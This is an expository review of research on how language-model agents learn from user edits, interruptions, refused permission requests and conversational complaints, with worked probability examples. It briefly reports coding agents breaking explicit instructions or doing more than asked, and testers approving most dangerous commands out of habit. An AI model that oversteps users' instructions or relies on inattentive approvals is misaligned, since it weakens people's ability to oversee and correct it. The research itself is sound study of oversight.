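Many software agents now run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can draft e-mails, operate websites and write code. People correct these agents by rewriting a draft, interrupting a run or refusing a proposed step. An edit is the closest of these to a recast, because when a user changes a drafted e-mail, the log contains the agent's version and the user's version of the same message, both written for the same request. Contrast theory requires this pairing, which an ordinary takeover doesn't provide.

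Users also resemble parents in that they seldom mean to teach. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that people edit a draft because they need the result, so they have a reason to do it well. They may still fix the greeting and leave a clumsy paragraph, much as a parent may supply a child's missing article but leave the verb wrong. Users may also change their minds about what they want the text to do. A user who reads a draft accepting an invitation and then decides to decline will rewrite most of it, although the draft was a good answer to the original request.

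### Three ways to train on an edit

Let *x* be the request and its context, *y* the agent's draft and *y*′ the user's version. Misra and colleagues compare three uses of this data:

- As a target to imitate: train the model π to make log π(*y*′|*x*) as high as possible.
- As the preferred version in a pair: maximise log σ(β log[π(*y*′|*x*)/π₀(*y*′|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*)]), where π₀ is the model before training and σ and β work as in Cai and colleagues' loss.
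- As a cost: learn to predict the edit distance between *y* and *y*′, then train the model to write drafts with a low predicted distance. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

Imitation doesn't use the rejected draft, just as HG-DAgger doesn't use the robot's rejected actions. It works well if users fully correct the draft. Misra and colleagues prove that if a user produces the ideal text in one edit with probability at least γ, the gap between the edited texts and the ideal is at most 1 − γ times the original gap. If γ is 0.3, up to 70 per cent of the gap could remain, and more edits of the same kind would not improve the guarantee.

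For preference training, the user's version only has to be better than the draft. The training assumes that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse, and that the difference in likelihood depends on how much better the text is. It also needs data that cover the texts the model might write.

Edit distance measures effort, which is a poor guide to how serious the mistake was. Deleting "not" from a sentence takes one edit and reverses the meaning, while turning a paragraph into bullet points may take dozens. Misra and colleagues analysed the cost-based method but left it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

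The choice of method also determines what an agent learns when the user leaves a draft unedited. Imitation treats the draft as an example to copy, and the cost method treats it as perfect. Preference training learns nothing from it, because the two terms in the formula cancel.

To test the first two uses, Misra and colleagues trained a small language model on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited e-mails. Another language model simulated the user. In training, this user was either thorough, editing each draft to satisfy every preference on a list, or partial, applying only some of them each time. The test user was always thorough. The table gives the average edit distance per draft during testing, divided by the draft's length.

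| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | E-mails, thorough editor | E-mails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation helped a lot on summaries when the editor was thorough and hardly at all when the editor was partial, as the theory predicts. Preference training did better than imitation with partial editors, but on summaries with a thorough editor it made the model worse. Preference-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues trimmed the repetitions before scoring. Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries, but on e-mails with the partial editor it was barely better than no training.

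### What one deleted sentence leaves open

Suppose an agent drafts a five-sentence e-mail to a customer that includes the sentence "The installation will cost £4,800." The user deletes that sentence and sends the rest. The user may want shorter e-mails, may consider prices confidential, or may have noticed that the figure was wrong. Seeing how the user edits two more drafts to the same customer would let the agent tell these explanations apart.

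| Reason for the deletion | A long draft with no price | A short draft with a correct price |
|---|---|---|
| The e-mail was too long | User cuts something | User leaves it alone |
| Prices are confidential | User leaves it alone | User deletes the price |
| The figure was wrong | User leaves it alone | User leaves it alone |

The first deletion already makes some explanations more likely than others. Suppose a user deletes a sentence containing a price from a five-sentence e-mail. A user who wants a shorter e-mail is equally likely to cut any sentence, so the chance of cutting this one is 20 per cent. A user who wants to keep prices private deletes it 90 per cent of the time. A user who spots a wrong figure usually corrects it, and deletes the sentence only 30 per cent of the time. If the three reasons were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities after the deletion are about 14, 64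 and 21 per cent.

Suppose the user now leaves a correct price in a short e-mail. If the probability of this is 0.1 when the reason is confidentiality and 0.9 when it is either of the other two, the probability of confidentiality falls from 64 to 17 per cent. The agent would learn much less if the e-mail went to a colleague, since the user may want to keep prices only from customers.

None of the three training methods makes these distinctions explicitly, so any of them could teach the agent to leave out prices even if the user wanted the correct figure.

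One response is to avoid guessing why users made a change. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people coordinate by e-mail, a language model is told "Do not infer motives" when it summarises how users changed the system's plans. From edits to e-mails, it records only changes to format and style, not to content such as specific dates. It would probably learn nothing from the deleted price, so it would avoid forming a false rule about prices but would also miss a real one.

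A user's verbal correction can clarify what an edit leaves ambiguous. In a constructed example from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants' memory, an assistant texts someone without checking with the user first. The user then tells it to check with them before messaging anyone else. This gives the assistant both a rule and its scope. If the user had only deleted the message, the assistant could not have known whether the problem was the wording, the recipient or sending it without permission.

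### Turning edits into written preferences

An agent can also write down its best explanation of an edit and use it next time. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced this approach as a framework called PRELUDE. The underlying model stays unchanged, and the user can read and correct the description. Their algorithm, CIPHER, works as follows:

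1. Find the past requests most similar to the new one, usually one or five of them.
2. Take the preference description stored with each and have a language model merge them into one.
3. Include the merged description in the instructions for the new draft.
4. After the user edits the draft, measure the edit distance. If it is small, store the description just used. Otherwise, ask the language model for a description that explains the edit, and store that instead.

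Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries and e-mails for 200 rounds each, using the language model GPT-4 as both agent and user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the document's source, which the agent did not know. For example, the preferred format was brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and questions and answers for film reviews. The table gives the total edit distance for the best version of each method on each task.

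| Method | Summaries | E-mails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, continually updated | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown to the model | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by nearly a third on summaries and by almost three-quarters on e-mails. Using a single description of the user's preferences for every document made the summaries worse than no learning, probably because the agent applied preferences where they did not belong. An agent therefore needs to learn which documents a preference applies to, as well as the preference itself.

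Less editing doesn't prove that the agent found the right preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preference for that document than to those for other sources. The version of CIPHER that saved the most e-mail editing passed only 36 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the four versions and not far above the 25 per cent expected by chance. A vague instruction to be brief and friendly might save a lot of editing without identifying what a particular user wanted.

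The tests with people were small. In 15 comparisons, seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summaries 73.3 per cent of the time over those of the method that shows past edits. Three people then edited 20 summaries, some from CIPHER and some from an agent that knew the true preference. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7 per cent of the other agent's. They were following preferences the researchers had given them, so this result is only weak evidence of how well CIPHER would infer a person's own preferences.

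*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers written preferences from the user's own writing instead of edits. This returns to learning from demonstrations, since the samples show how someone writes but contain no rejected version. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) warns that making people write summaries from scratch for this purpose would probably worsen their experience.

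A more recent method also records when a preference applies. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turns recorded coding sessions into simulated users who can react to a different agent. Language models list what the user wanted in each session, the criteria for accepting the work and the conditions under which each request arose. For example, if the real user objected when an agent saved a change to the project too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent makes the same mistake.

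Kim and colleagues replayed 89 sessions with one agent told to avoid the actions that the real user had rejected and another told to repeat them. They scored each replay on how much of the work the agent finished and how many messages it needed from the user. The agent told to avoid the actions did better in 52 sessions, worse in 23 and equally well in 14. The difference was not statistically significant when the simulated user relied on a script of the real user's original messages. The test shows that written criteria and conditions can preserve what a user objected to, but not that an agent would learn to avoid those actions by itself, because a language model had already identified them and written the instructions. In about half of the replays that Kim and colleagues checked for errors, the simulated user asked for work that the real user never requested.

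### When users interrupt web and coding agents

Edits arrive after the agent has produced something, but people also step in during a run. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they completed 400 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override. People stepped in for several reasons:

- The agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop.
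- The agent was acting against a preference. Sometimes the user had not stated it, and noticed that the brand of toothpaste mattered only when the agent picked one.
- The page was too difficult for the agent, as with a test designed to keep out automated programs.
- The user wanted to prevent an error that might be impossible to undo.

Only some of these interventions are evidence against what the agent did. For example, a user who solves a puzzle that the agent can't solve isn't forbidding any of the agent's actions.

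Participants also differed in how they intervened, and Huq and colleagues sorted them into four groups. One group almost never intervened, one intervened late and kept control, one intervened often, and one made brief, early corrections and then handed control back. An agent can therefore learn less from a lack of intervention by someone in the first group than by someone in the third.

Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene, leaving out the group of users who almost never did. Their best model was right on 85.3 per cent of 251 test steps, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention. The F1 score for interventions is more informative because it is high only if a model predicts most interventions with few false alarms. The best model scored 0.302 out of 1, while always predicting an intervention scored 0.257. The paper reports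 an accuracy improvement of more than 60 percentage points over untrained models that did far worse than always predicting no intervention.

Even so, the predictions may be useful. Sixteen people tried an agent that asked for input only when a model predicted they would intervene, and its average rating was 36.8 per cent higher than the original agent's. But twelve of them had never used the original, so the comparison is partly between different people.

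For coding agents, the evidence comes from much larger records of ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7 per cent. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something failed, so it is much broader than a count of forbidden actions. Only 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote remained in the saved version of the project. Most of the rest was code that people deleted or chose not to save. A deletion is closer to a stop than to a recast because it leaves no corrected version beside the original.

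Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers objected to. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of visible disagreement in 20,574 sessions, some of which came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In 38.3 per cent of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, so the developer's correction added no new rule, though it may have shown how much the old one mattered. In 10.2 per cent, the agent had done more than it was asked, and these episodes are more informative about limits the developer had not stated.

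Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.3 per cent of episodes, and 91.5 per cent of those required the developer to correct the agent explicitly. The logs did not capture developers who silently rejected an agent's work or fixed the code themselves. An agent that learned from the conversations alone would therefore mistake some rejected work for accepted work.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with at least 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per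 cent for newer users.

These trends are compatible. A new user who approves each step has less need to interrupt, while an experienced one may let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The experienced user's interruptions are then more deliberate signals, but an uninterrupted step is weaker evidence of approval because nobody had to review it. Anthropic notes that the product asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect users changing their settings. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

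### What a refused permission request reveals

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's original default, which was to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. A refusal is unusually precise negative evidence because the log contains the exact action the user rejected before it happened. There is no need to choose how many steps before the intervention to count as bad. The user also didn't have to predict what the agent would do next.

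An agent cannot tell from a refusal alone why the user refused or how broadly the refusal applies. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old records and the user says no. The user may object to all deletions, to deleting this folder, or to deleting anything before making a backup. The user may also have misread the request or prefer to do the job themselves. The agent could distinguish between some of these reasons by asking to delete another folder, or to delete the same one after a backup. It learns what to do instead only if the user explains.

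Approvals are weaker evidence than they appear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. To find out how carefully people read these requests, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

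These figures can go into the earlier calculation for silence. If nearly all ordinary requests are harmless, the chance of refusing a harmless one is about 3 per cent. An approval then multiplies the odds that a command was dangerous by 0.864/0.97, or 0.89, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. After 50 requests, the factors are 0.98 and 1.7, so either answer is only weak evidence of whether a command was dangerous. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But clicking out of habit would explain the decline over a session.

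Users reject an agent's plans far more often than its commands. Anthropic reports that they turn down 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, a user may reject a plan only because another would be better, so a rejected plan is less likely than a refused command to have crossed a limit.

Many users also approve actions before seeing them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance, often one broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. Users write such rules because they are tired of being asked, so an agent should not infer that everything a rule covers is acceptable.

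In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most permission requests with a program that blocks risky actions. The program blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the study. It may well make the agent safer, but its refusals reflect its own criteria, and users will refuse actions even less often.

### Is feedback in conversation too noisy?

Most people who use language models correct them by replying "that's wrong" or "make it shorter", rather than by editing the text in place or pressing a stop button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two large public collections of conversations to study whether such replies are good training data.

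Praise was a poor guide. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in one collection they were also of lower quality, partly because some users praised the model for going along with harmful requests. A model trained to repeat whatever users praised would learn from those cases too.

Training on users' complaints gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write new answers to requests whose first answer had drawn a complaint. It wrote one set after seeing the complaints and one without seeing them, and the researchers trained small models on each. With WildChat conversations as the source, using the complaints raised one small model's score on short questions from 5.77 to 6.32, but lowered its score on a separate test of longer, more complex questions from 51.66 to 31.80. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that a model trained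 to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree that such feedback is ineffective. They first removed complaints that reflected only one person's needs. For example, one person may ask for a pasta recipe and later say it should be vegan, but the next person who asks may not want a vegan one. A language model classified only 47.9 per cent of the complaints as applicable to everyone who asked the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86.1 per cent of its classifications.

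Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had two models revise the answers with and without the remaining complaints. On real conversations, seeing the complaints raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one. Part of this gain follows from the automatic measure, which counted a problem as fixed if the new answer addressed the complaint. Agreement between the measure and human annotators was also low on this data. The evidence is better for answers into which the researchers had inserted errors, because the annotators mostly agreed with the measure there. The smaller model fixed 77.9 per cent of these errors with feedback and 42.7 per cent without it.

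They also found a reason why earlier work might have missed the benefit. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision in just 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one. Studies that rely on such judges, including Liu and colleagues', may therefore understate the value of feedback.

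The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. Liu and colleagues trained models to give different answers to other people, which requires the complaint to apply more widely. A request for vegan pasta belongs in a description of that user's preferences, like those CIPHER keeps. It becomes noise only when a developer uses it to change the model for everyone.
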